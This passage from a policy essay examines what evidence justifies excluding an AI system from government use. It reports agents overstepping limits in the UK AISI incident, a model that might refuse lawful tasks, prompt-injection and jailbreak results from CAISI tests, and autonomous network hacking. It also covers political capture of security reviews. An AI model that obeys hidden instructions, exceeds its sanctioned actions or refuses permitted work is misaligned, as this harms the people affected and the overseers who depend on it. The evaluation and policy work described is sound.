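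2. **A separate risk assessment.** The Pentagon's regulation assigned this to the under secretary for intelligence, and Michael did it instead. An analyst outside the negotiations would have been more likely to ask how Anthropic could reach a model on the Pentagon's own network.
3. **Considering milder measures.** Hegseth signed the required statement but left no analysis behind it. One natural option was to run a fixed copy of Claude that Anthropic couldn't touch. Anyone who looked into it would have found that the Pentagon was doing so already.
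4. **Notice and a reply before the decision.** The Pentagon skipped section 4713's 30-day reply period by using the urgent route, and section 3252 had no equivalent. Anthropic's sworn explanation would have exposed the error directly.
5. **The report to Congress.** Hegseth sent the letters without the required discussion of alternatives, and the committees didn't ask for more. A fuller letter might have led a committee's staff to question the claim, but only if somebody there knew how the Pentagon ran the model.
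6. **Reconsideration.** Anthropic got this chance after the exclusion had taken effect. By the time the Pentagon's decision arrived in June, Michael had long since stopped making the claim under oath, and the Pentagon kept the exclusion anyway.
7. **Court review.** This is where the claim fell apart. Michael dropped it on March 24, fifteen days after Anthropic sued. Lin then treated the mistake as a strong reason to set the designation aside, while the D.C. Circuit upheld the other exclusion on the separate ground that Claude might refuse a lawful task.

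## What evidence should it take to call an AI system unsafe?

Neither court in Anthropic's case examined Claude, which left the Pentagon to judge whether it was dangerous. Officials can misjudge this even with plenty of evidence if that evidence doesn't bear on their claim. For example, the Pentagon's memo on Anthropic made a claim about remote access that the people who installed Claude could have checked.

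Suppose the Harbor Service gathers everything it can about Lantern before it decides. It collects test results, a description of where Lantern runs and who can update it, reports of missed containers, documents on Tidewell's owners, and an intelligence report.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A test shows how one copy of a system behaved on the inputs somebody chose. Its great advantage is that Tidewell can repeat it and dispute the result. Tests find common faults easily but can't prove that a rare one is absent. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, which argues for testing Chinese models before restricting them, gives an example of a fault that is easy to miss. The security firm CrowdStrike found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers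 sensitive. A tester who didn't mention those subjects would have missed the fault. The finding also doesn't show whether anyone intended it.

Engineers can also establish where a model runs, where its data goes and who can change it, which is sometimes enough to settle a question. If Lantern runs on a Harbor Service computer with no outside connection, Tidewell can't read the manifests, whatever its intentions. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief on Chinese models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), concluded that running such a model locally or on a trusted host greatly reduces the data risk that comes with the developer's own app. But officials who know who has access still don't know whether anyone would abuse it, or how many mistakes the model makes.

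Incidents are the most vivid evidence, though their causes are often unclear. On July 28, 2026, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. AI agents in a hacking test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to AISI's *Incident Report*. This shows more convincingly than any simulation that agents can overstep their limits. But AISI had given them open internet access and switched off some safety filters, so officials can't tell from the incident how often they would misbehave in an ordinary office. To estimate that, officials would also need to know how many times the agents had run without trouble.

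Ownership papers and foreign statutes show who could give the supplier orders, but they don't show that anyone has done so. Unlike a test result, this evidence usually stays valid when the supplier updates the product.

Secret intelligence may be the only evidence of a hidden plan, and outsiders can't check it. ICD 203, a directive for American intelligence analysts, requires them to describe how credible their sources are, separate facts from assumptions and consider other explanations. It also defines terms of likelihood as probability ranges, so "very unlikely" means a 5 to 20 percent chance. An official who receives a report on Tidewell should ask for all of this, and should also ask whether two reports that seem to agree came from the same informer.

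### The American evaluations of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested AI models for the US government. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds.

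NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI built privately with universities and other agencies. The best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

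The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on American frontier models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528 then answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

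The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. GPT-5 mini, the comparison model according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), also cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance.

For a government buyer, the hijacking result is probably the most important of these findings, because an agent with access to official email will read messages from strangers. Jailbreaking matters less when only the agency's own staff can type requests, and price is irrelevant to safety. NIST's announcement presented all the findings together, under a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates". That made it harder for skeptical readers to separate the security results from the promotion of American industry.

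Hartford made this complaint at length in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He develops open models, including some that don't refuse requests. He objected that NIST had blurred the difference between DeepSeek's app, which sends prompts to servers in China, and a downloaded copy, which sends nothing. CAISI had tested downloaded weights, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), so Hartford's objection applies more to the broad warnings in the announcement than to the measurements. The measurements describe the models' behavior and can't show what DeepSeek does with anyone's data.

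CAISI compared DeepSeek with only one other open model, gpt-oss, though Hartford wrongly said there were none. NIST's announcement gives a single hijacking figure for the American frontier models as a group, so readers can't tell how much of the gap between them and DeepSeek is specific to DeepSeek and how much is typical of open models.

He also objected to the private benchmarks because outsiders can't reproduce the results. That makes the results hard for a company to answer. But developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, and then score better than they should. DeepSeek's own figures for its later V4 Pro model put it level with American models about two months old. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), which included unpublished tests, put it about eight months behind. CAISI had also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the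 ones that made DeepSeek look bad. A government that wants to exclude a company because of a private test could let a neutral laboratory rerun the test.

Some of the 2025 findings no longer held within a year. V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. In NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, a model from another Chinese developer, and none succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to invent new attacks, the model resisted them longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software.

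An official who banned GLM-5.2 because "Chinese models are easy to hijack" would have relied on last year's evidence about a different company. Just Security predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing a sound set of security standards. That may be right, but nobody has set the passing marks, and the GLM-5.2 results make it less certain.

Findings can also change as people repeat them. CAISI measured the 12-times figure for hijacking, but Meinhardt and colleagues reported it for jailbreaking. An agency that copied the number from their brief would defend itself against the wrong kind of attack.

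These tests can be quick. CAISI and AISI published joint results on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, a week after its release. But a former State Department official recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week and that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. By November 2026, CAISI, which the government had renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

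### Versions and hosting arrangements

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers, not through the online service that the developer, Z.ai, sells. It warned that results from that service might differ, especially for security. A finding that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking is therefore stronger evidence about the downloaded model than about the product most people would use through Z.ai's website.

The comparison with American models has a similar limit. In the security tests, CAISI ran those models with their companies' protective filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 with no added filter. This fairly compares what users would get by default, but an agency could add its own filter to GLM-5.2, and neither result would describe that filtered system.

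More training can change a model substantially without changing its design. GLM-5.3 has the same design as GLM-5.2 but performs significantly better after further training, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). A model can also behave differently in different languages. NIST reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

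An advantage of open weights is that a test result remains true of the downloaded file, whereas a company can replace a model on its own servers overnight. But anyone with the file can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, so a good refusal score is weak evidence of what a determined criminal could do with it.

Small choices by the testers also affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. On ExploitBench, a test of attacks on browser software, CAISI measured its score at 21.4 percent, with a standard error of 0.9. Two weeks later, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 reported a higher score for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, 24 percent, probably because the setup differed. Error margins usually cover random variation between runs but not differences in setup.

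### A British hacking test

On December 1, 2026, AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network had stronger security than AISI's earlier ones, and its builders had not deliberately planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed.

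GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts to hack a network. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 attempts before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Sol's failures suggest that the network was not easy to hack.

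AISI had disabled the models' hacking safeguards, no one was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test is therefore strong evidence of what the model can do if someone steals it or gets past its safeguards. To estimate the danger from the public version, officials would also need to know how well the safeguards hold and how quickly a real security team would notice the intrusion.

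Even then, the result would be a poor reason to stop an agency from buying the model. The main danger is that criminals will use it against other people's networks, and they can do that whether or not the Harbor Service is a customer. The evidence better supports other responses, such as limiting who may use the model without safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their own resilience. A buyer does have reason to worry if it plans to give an AI agent wide access to its systems, because AISI's July incident shows that agents may exceed their instructions.

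The Chinese models that American officials worry about are worse at hacking than the strongest American models. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an easier simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If skill at hacking were enough to make a product unfit for government use, officials would have to exclude the American products first. The case against Kimi K3 has to depend on something else, such as its weak safeguards or its developer's ties to China.

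### Kaspersky and Xiaomi

The Department of Homeland Security relied on the supplier's circumstances when it ordered civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2017. It cited ties between some company officials and Russian intelligence, and Russian laws that let the intelligence services compel the company to help. It also pointed out that antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer. The department didn't publish any test that had found malicious code. It let Kaspersky reply in writing, then confirmed the order that December.

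In October 2017, newspapers reported that Israeli spies had watched Russian hackers use Kaspersky's software to search for American secrets. Kaspersky replied that its program had collected secret files from a home computer because they contained suspected malware, and that the company had deleted them. Antivirus programs are supposed to collect suspected malware, so the collection itself fits both accounts. An official deciding between them would need to know what happened to the files afterward, and probably only intelligence could show that.

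The Commerce Department used much the same reasoning for its wider ban in 2024. According to Just Security's summary, Commerce found that the software's access to users' machines was an unacceptable risk, however well the product worked, because Russian law could compel Kaspersky to cooperate. Kaspersky offered to let outsiders check its products, but Commerce didn't think this would be enough. The company protested that officials had relied on theoretical concerns instead of examining its software.

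Commerce had the better argument. Antivirus software needs constant updates and, as with DJI's drones, no inspection can rule out a harmful one later. The argument depends on facts a company can dispute, such as which country's laws apply to it, who controls the updates and how much access the software has. Its weakness is that it applies to almost any software company under a hostile government, including the many that would never do harm.

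Just Security suggests Kaspersky as a precedent for acting against Moonshot. The comparison works well for an app or service that Moonshot runs, but much less well for a copy of Kimi K3 downloaded to an American server, because Moonshot can't update that copy or see the data it processes. Just Security argues that a local copy still has security flaws and repeats Chinese propaganda. Testers can measure both directly, so officials don't need to infer them from the developer's nationality.

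Xiaomi's case shows that an argument from the supplier's position can be weak. In January 2021 the Pentagon listed the Chinese phone maker as a military company under an older law, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The Pentagon relied mainly on Xiaomi's heavy investment in 5G and artificial intelligence and on a state award its founder had won for his services to Chinese socialism. Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the listing in March, noting that more than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award. The Pentagon agreed to drop the listing in May.

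Evidence should change an official's mind only if it is more likely to turn up when the company is dangerous than when it is harmless. A Chinese executive whose company makes only phones could easily win a prize for business success, so the prize barely helps distinguish a military supplier from any other large firm. A law that forces Kaspersky to help Russian spies has a much closer connection to the harm. Judges don't always require such a connection. The D.C. Circuit, for example, inferred state assistance from DJI's status as a technology center.

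### How sure officials should be

Officials can almost never be certain that a system is dangerous, and waiting for certainty would leave some dangerous systems in use. Decision theory has a simple rule for how sure they should be before excluding one. Let C be the harm from excluding a safe system, including the supplier's losses and the work its users can no longer do. Let L be the harm from leaving a dangerous system in use.

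If the probability that a system is dangerous is p, excluding it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C, where C is the loss from excluding a safe system. Leaving it in use has an expected loss of p × L, where L is the loss from leaving a dangerous system in use. Exclusion is the better choice when p is greater than C/(C + L).

Suppose, for illustration, that wrongly excluding Lantern would do 100 units of harm and that leaving it in use would do 900 if it is dangerous. The threshold for excluding it is then a 100/(100 + 900), or 10 percent, probability that it is dangerous.

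Before testing, officials think 5 percent of systems like Lantern are dangerous. Their test detects 80 percent of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. Among 1,000 such systems, the test would flag 40 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 safe ones. So if the test flags Lantern, the chance that Lantern is dangerous is 40 out of 135, or about 30 percent. The Harbor Service should then exclude it, even though it is more likely to be safe than dangerous.

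Tidewell then sends its logs about the redesigned form. Officials judge that the company would be five times as likely to have such logs if Lantern were safe as if it were dangerous. This lowers the odds of danger from 40:95 to 8:95, a probability of about 8 percent. That is below the threshold, so Lantern should stay.

| Stage | Probability of danger | Expected cost of leaving it in use | Expected cost of excluding it | Better choice |
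|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 5% | 45 | 95 | Leave |
| After a positive test | about 30% | 267 | 70 | Exclude |
| After the rebuttal | about 8% | 70 | 92 | Leave |

By these figures, an official who decided before reading the reply would have made the wrong choice, even though they used a reasonable test correctly. The calculation also supports the government's case for acting on modest evidence. When one kind of mistake does nine times as much harm as the other, even a danger that an intelligence analyst calls "very unlikely" can justify an exclusion.

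### Limits of the calculation

The rule compares exclusion only with doing nothing. Officials usually have other options, and ignoring them makes exclusion look better than it is. Suppose the Harbor Service can isolate Lantern and inspect some containers by hand, at a cost of 20, and that this would prevent nine-tenths of the loss. This mitigation would be the best choice whenever the probability of danger is between about 2.5 and 42 percent. That range includes both the 30 percent after the test and the 8 percent after the rebuttal, so the Service should not have excluded Lantern at either stage.

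People will also disagree about the values. Tidewell might put L at 400, which raises the threshold to 20 percent. A security official who imagines a bomb in a container might put it at 9,900, which lowers the threshold to 1 percent. If L is large enough, almost any suspicion justifies a ban, so an official who wants a ban can justify it by describing a terrible enough disaster. It helps to make officials write down their values and apply them to rival products with the same fault. Officials may also underestimate C, because the supplier and its customers bear the harm of a wrongful exclusion, while the official gets the blame for an attack.

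The starting probability matters just as much. If only 1 percent of similar systems are dangerous, a positive test raises the probability that Lantern is dangerous to about 7.5 percent, and Lantern stays in use even without a rebuttal. Officials can estimate the starting probability of common faults from similar products, but they can't confidently estimate it for sabotage by an AI developer, because too few cases are known.

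Officials also usually don't know how accurate their tests are. CAISI can measure how often attackers hijack a model in a simulation, but nobody has tracked enough models in real use to learn how often a bad score leads to harm. Officials may also count the same evidence twice, for example when an intelligence report prompts a test and then appears in the file as separate confirmation. A guilty supplier has a strong incentive to forge a good rebuttal, so the factor of five is justified only if somebody checks the logs.

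The numbers are therefore too uncertain for officials to treat the answer as a measurement. The calculation is still useful because officials have to state their beliefs to do it, and the company can then see which one to challenge. If Tidewell and the Harbor Service agree about the test but disagree about L, more testing won't settle the dispute.

### A minimum evidence file

An official should be able to put the basic case for an exclusion into a short file. In an emergency, much of it could be rough and follow a temporary halt by a few days. The name of an informer can go in a secret annex, but the version and configuration will rarely need to be secret. A mandate would need further proof, because a system can be safe and still not be worth requiring. For an exclusion of Lantern, the file should contain at least the following:

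- Version. The exact release that the Service examined, with a digital fingerprint of the file so that others can confirm they have the same one. If the order also covers future versions, the file explains why the evidence applies to them.
- Configuration. Where Lantern runs, which safeguards are on, what data and systems it can reach, and who can update it.
- Threat. Who could cause what harm, and how. "A shipping line could get weapons past inspection by leaving the weight column blank" is specific enough for Tidewell to answer.
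- Test method. Who chose the manifests, how many they used, and how rival products did on the same ones. If the worry is that criminals will misuse a system, the test should measure how much more they can do with it than without it. Evaluators call this uplift, and in November 2026 the government released draft guidance on measuring it, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment. If there was no test, the file says so and explains what the Service relied on instead.
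- Uncertainty. The estimated probability of danger, the test's known error rates, the faults it could not have detected, and any disagreement among the analysts.
- Alternatives. What it would cost to isolate Lantern, block its updates or inspect more containers by hand, and how much danger would remain.
- What would change the finding. For example, the Service might agree to lift the ban if a repaired Lantern catches at least 95 of 100 suspicious manifests on the new form. If it objects to Tidewell's part-owner instead, it should say whether a sale of that stake would be enough.

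## How are such reviews captured or politicized, and what resists it?

An evidence file for Lantern could meet every requirement and still be worthless if officials wrote it to support a decision already made. This can happen in several ways, which need different remedies.

The President might announce that Lantern must be banned before any engineer has examined it, leaving the engineers to justify the decision. Tidewell's main competitor might supply the complaint. The Harbor Service might be negotiating a contract with Tidewell while deciding whether the company is a security risk, as Michael was when he assessed Anthropic. Officials might find a real risk and then offer to overlook it if Tidewell builds an office in a swing state. Or Congress might ban Lantern and the executive might decline to enforce the ban. Courts are less likely to review the last two cases, because they mostly hear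 from people who complain, and both outcomes can suit Tidewell very well.

### Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel

In December 2023, the Japanese company Nippon Steel agreed to buy U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion. Its offer was nearly 60 percent higher than an earlier bid from an American competitor, Cleveland-Cliffs, according to a Harvard Law Review comment, *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*. The United Steelworkers union opposed the sale. U.S. Steel had large plants in Pennsylvania, a state that both Democrats and Republicans hoped to win in the 2024 election.

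On March 14, 2024, President Biden said it was "vital" that U.S. Steel stay American-owned. His *Statement on the United States Steel Corporation* (2024) promised steelworkers his support and did not mention national security. CFIUS received the companies' notice of the deal that day, according to the White House's later order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel Corporation*. The companies say they filed it three days earlier. Either way, Biden took a position before the committee had started work. The steelworkers' union endorsed him for reelection on March 20.

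The review lasted until December, and Biden blocked the deal on January 3, 2025. Three days later, in their *Petition for Review*, U.S. Steel and Nippon Steel (2025) called the process a sham. They alleged that CFIUS raised no security concern for five months, then sent a 17-page letter on the Saturday of a holiday weekend and wanted an answer within one business day. When the companies asked why, staff said they were in "listen mode" and could not discuss it.

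These are one side's allegations, and the deal went through before any court ruled on them. BusinessWorld reported that a White House spokesperson defended the review. According to The Japan Times (2024), a December 2024 CFIUS letter also describes many meetings and calls, and three revised proposals from the companies. But those meetings could include ones at which officials only listened, so both accounts may be accurate.

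The companies also alleged that Cleveland-Cliffs had worked with the union's president, David McCall, to stop the sale. They said Lourenco Goncalves, who ran Cleveland-Cliffs, phoned Nippon Steel's banker in February 2024 and warned that the White House would block the purchase unless Nippon Steel agreed to split U.S. Steel with him. In March he reportedly told a large investor that "CFIUS is just cover for a President to kill a deal." An executive has reasons to exaggerate his influence to investors, so this is weak evidence of what happened inside the White House, but it is much better evidence that a losing bidder saw the security review as a second chance at U.S. Steel.

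### The security case for blocking the sale

The government did have security reasons. In a letter that August, CFIUS worried that Nippon Steel might cut American production, leaving transport, construction and farming short of steel (Alper, 2024, *US fears Nippon bid for US Steel could hit vital steel supplies*). It also thought U.S. Steel would be less likely to ask for tariffs on foreign steel if a foreign steelmaker owned it. In January, Biden's *Statement on the President's Order Regarding the Proposed Acquisition* (2025) added that the defense industry depends on domestic steel. McCall said the decision had safeguarded national security (Fortune, 2025).

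These arguments don't assume that Japan is hostile. The tariff argument is stronger, because a company that exports steel to the United States loses money when its own subsidiary wins a trade case. Production could also fall under American owners, who close plants too, and U.S. Steel was warning that it might have to do so if the sale failed. CSIS's *Understanding Trump's Decision to Approve the Nippon Steel Deal* notes that the companies had offered to maintain U.S. Steel's capacity for ten years and to keep Nippon Steel out of U.S. Steel's trade cases.

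The companies had other evidence of unusual treatment. No President had blocked any of the 56 deals that Japanese investors brought to CFIUS from 2021 to 2023. In September 2024, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups told Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen they feared CFIUS was being used "to further political agendas", according to AJOT. Yellen had said that April that Biden hadn't specifically called the sale a national security issue.

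But wanting votes doesn't explain the timing of the final decision. By January 2025 the election was over, and Biden had not been a candidate since July. He may have believed the security argument all along, or he may have wanted to keep a promise. Because he announced his answer before the review was finished, an outsider can't use the review to decide between these explanations.

### Bargaining over a security finding

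Trump had also opposed the sale as a candidate. In April 2025 he ordered CFIUS to review it again from the beginning and gave the committee 45 days, according to Weil, a law firm. He approved it on June 13. In his order, he affirmed Biden's finding that the purchase might threaten national security but said an agreement with the companies could adequately reduce the threat. Fortune pointed out that the order doesn't describe the threat in any detail.

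Two Presidents therefore made the same finding but reached opposite results. Many of the companies' promises had hardly changed, since the companies had already offered Biden a board with a majority of American citizens, a headquarters in Pittsburgh and protection for domestic production. But according to CSIS, Nippon Steel's promised investment grew from $2.7 billion in September 2024 to $14 billion. The government also received a "golden share", which lets it veto certain company decisions, including closing plants and moving jobs abroad.

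This can be defended on security grounds. If the danger is that a foreign owner will let American steel production shrink, more investment and a veto over closures address it directly. The Harvard Law Review comment argues that a veto is more flexible than a fixed list of prohibitions, because the company can try to persuade the government not to use it. The comment also points out that the company had to consent.

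However, an official using the security finding only as a bargaining chip would also ask for money and control. An administration that can find a risk without describing it, and then demand money or control in exchange for tolerating it, benefits from finding more risks. Consent is a limited protection for a company whose alternative is a ban. One check is to ask whether each condition reduces the risk in the finding. The veto over plant closures clearly does, but the veto over moving the headquarters is harder to connect to the supply of steel.

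"We have a golden share, which I control," Trump said, according to Fortune. He added that he was a little concerned about what other presidents might do with it. In September 2025, the government used the share to stop U.S. Steel from ending raw steel processing at a plant in Granite City, Illinois, the Associated Press reported in *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant*. That use fits the original finding. But the share has no end date, and a future President could use it for purposes much less related to steel.

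An AI company could face the same kind of bargain. The Harbor Service might find that Tidewell's foreign part-owner is a risk, then agree to keep Lantern if Tidewell gives the government a veto over its updates. That condition would at least concern the risk, unlike a promise to hire 200 people in Ohio.

### The TikTok law

In the TikTok case, the executive declined to act on a danger that Congress had already identified. In 2024 large majorities of both parties passed a law aimed at the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance. It barred American companies from distributing, maintaining or updating TikTok from January 19, 2025, unless the app was free of Chinese control. As with Kaspersky, officials relied on what a foreign government could force the supplier to do. They feared that China could make ByteDance hand over data on some 170 million American users or secretly change what those users saw.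 The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before it took effect, mainly because of the data concern.

Trump took office on January 20 and told the Justice Department not to enforce the law. Congress had allowed one 90-day extension, but only if the President certified that a genuine sale was under way. Brookings argues that such a certification would have been false, so Trump instead promised not to enforce the law and kept renewing the promise.

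Attorney General Pam Bondi sent letters to companies such as Apple and Google explaining why they could keep doing business with TikTok. She wrote that the ban had to give way to the President's "core presidential national security and foreign affairs powers", according to Savage. In some of the letters, she also wrote that the Justice Department was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" against the companies for breaking the law, Lawfare reports.

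The delay is partly defensible. Prosecutors always choose which cases to bring, and Congress had wanted a sale more than a shutdown. If Trump had enforced the law on the first day, there might have been little left to sell. A deal followed in January 2026, when a joint venture in which ByteDance holds a minority stake took over TikTok's American business.

But ordinary discretion means passing over some cases, usually because there are too few lawyers, and doesn't normally extend to suspending a law for everyone and forgiving violations in advance. Executive Functions' *Trump's Continuing Illegal Refusal to Enforce the TikTok Ban* calls the policy "blatantly unlawful". The promise not to enforce the law also didn't make the data any safer in the meantime. Trump had tried to ban TikTok himself in 2020 and later credited it with helping him win young voters. That doesn't prove why he changed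 his mind, but a skeptic would want a security explanation for the change, which a claim of presidential power doesn't provide.

The delay also made the companies dependent on the President. The law's fines could reach $5,000 per user, and a promise not to collect them offers little protection in court. Judges have sometimes protected people who relied on an official's assurance that their conduct was legal, but rarely those who relied on a promise not to prosecute, according to another analysis in Lawfare. Bondi's letters contained both kinds of statement. The companies therefore have good reason to avoid annoying the administration, perhaps more than they would under an enforced ban or no ban.

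### Political donations and tariff exemptions

Cases like these show what can happen, but not how often. Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, measured political favoritism in a related kind of decision. In 2018 the first Trump administration began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods, and importers could ask for exemptions on particular products. The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative alone decided requests. It was supposed to consider whether the tariff would do serious harm, whether buyers could find the product elsewhere, and whether the product was strategically important to China.

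Companies and others made 52,747 requests for tariff exemptions. The researchers analyzed 7,015 of them, all from publicly traded companies with complete data. The government approved 1,022 of these, or 14.6 percent. For each company, the researchers added up its lobbying spending and the donations from its political action committee, a fund that collects money from employees and other affiliates to give to candidates. They used figures from the 2016 election, before the tariffs existed, so companies could not have donated in order to escape them. They then estimated how the money was related to approval with a probit model, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, allowing for factors such as company size, industry and the official criteria.

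| One standard deviation more of | Change in the chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Donations to Republicans | +3.94 percentage points |
| Donations to Democrats | −3.40 percentage points |
| Lobbying | +2.15 percentage points |

The extra Republican donations would raise an average company's chance of approval from 14.6 to about 18.5 percent, and the extra Democratic donations would lower it to about 11.2 percent. Requests that met the official criteria also did better, so the process was not entirely political. Fotak and colleagues estimate that without political connections the government would have approved about 928 requests instead of 1,022. That difference understates the distortion, because the exemptions some companies gained are partly offset by those others lost.

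The result for Democratic donations is the most revealing, because it is hard to see how giving to the other party could make a company's facts worse. Lobbying, by contrast, might help a company by giving officials useful information, and donations to Republicans might buy a chance to explain the facts. Companies that give to Democrats might differ in some other way that matters, but the donation results held up when the researchers excluded solidly Republican states and the industries that give most to Republicans, and when they controlled for each company's number of employees. The lobbying result was less reliable and lost statistical significance in several of these tests.

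They also looked at exemptions from the steel and aluminum tariffs of the same year. The Commerce Department handled those with help from other agencies and posted the requests for public comment, and an inspector general oversaw the process. Among 14,671 requests, neither donations nor lobbying was measurably associated with approval. This is encouraging, but it can't show which safeguard made the difference. The government also approved almost 89 percent of those requests, so companies needed favors less.

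Ludema, Mayda and Mishra (2013), in *Protection for Free*, examined tariff suspensions that companies sought from Congress between 1999 and 2006. Congress was less likely to grant one when other companies objected. These bills needed unanimous consent, so a single objection could be enough to block a suspension. Competitors often know things that officials don't, and some of their objections were probably sound, but a self-serving objection can look the same on paper.

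The tariff study covers a single administration and acknowledges that others might behave differently. The researchers' article for the Cato Institute concludes more cautiously that American institutions don't prevent an administration from using exemptions this way. The study's percentages can't be applied to security reviews, which involve far fewer cases and different officials. Repeating the study for CFIUS would be difficult because its filings are confidential. Outsiders can see which companies were added to the Entity List but not which ones its committee considered and left off.

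### *Trump v. Slaughter*

One way to protect reviewers from political pressure is to make them hard to fire. Congress did this for members of many commissions, relying on a 1935 Supreme Court decision, *Humphrey's Executor*. That decision allowed Congress to bar the President from dismissing a member of the Federal Trade Commission without a good reason, such as neglect of duty.

The Supreme Court overruled it six to three on June 29, 2026, in a case brought by Rebecca Slaughter, a commissioner whom Trump had dismissed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the President, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who uses it. On this reasoning, an agency uses that power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against private parties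 or sues them for the government. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that no clause of the Constitution specifically mentions removal, and that the decision upset more than a century of practice.

The ruling changes little for CFIUS or the Federal Acquisition Security Council, because the President could already dismiss the heads of their member agencies. It matters more for bodies Congress might create. If Congress set up an AI commission with power to ban products, it probably could not protect the commissioners from dismissal. The National Transportation Safety Board, which reviews emergency action against pilots, has a similar structure, and its members may also lose their protection.

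On the same day, however, the justices upheld job protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history. They did not decide whether Congress can protect lower-ranking officials or the judges of specialized courts. Chief Justice John Roberts also acknowledged that not every office Congress creates has executive power, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). A laboratory that only tested AI systems and published the results might have a better claim to independence than a commission that banned them, but this is far from certain because Roberts's examples were the courts and the Federal Reserve. Ordinary federal judges keep their positions for life, which makes court review more important.

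Congress can also set rules for how a commission acts. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party. But under such rules, a President who can dismiss the minority members can leave the commission unable to act. That would prevent any ban on Lantern, whether wrongful or necessary.

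### The case for elected control

Many people would say a President should control these decisions. Roberts wrote that officials must be removable so that they stay "accountable to the President, and the President to the people", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. Voters can't remove a commissioner they have never heard of. Protecting experts from the President doesn't remove their own interests and political opinions. Both main parties' candidates opposed the sale of U.S. Steel in 2024, so it would be strange to call Biden's decision to block it undemocratic.

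This argument is strongest on questions of value. Laboratory tests can't determine how much foreign ownership of the steel industry a country should accept, or how much risk an army should take with an AI supplier. In the calculation about Lantern, an elected official has a good claim to decide how bad it would be to miss a dangerous container or to ban a safe product, but being elected doesn't help the official estimate the probability that Lantern is faulty.

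Voters also need to know officials' real reasons in order to hold them accountable. If Biden wanted to keep U.S. Steel American-owned mainly for the workers' sake, he could have said so and asked Congress for a law. The CFIUS statute let him act only on national security grounds. Congress is elected too, and Trump set aside its decision when he refused to enforce the TikTok law.

### What each safeguard blocks

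No single safeguard works against every kind of misuse, and officials can comply with most of them on paper without changing how they decide.

| Safeguard | Helps most against | Does little against |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of several agencies | An agency that is both customer and judge | An order from the top |
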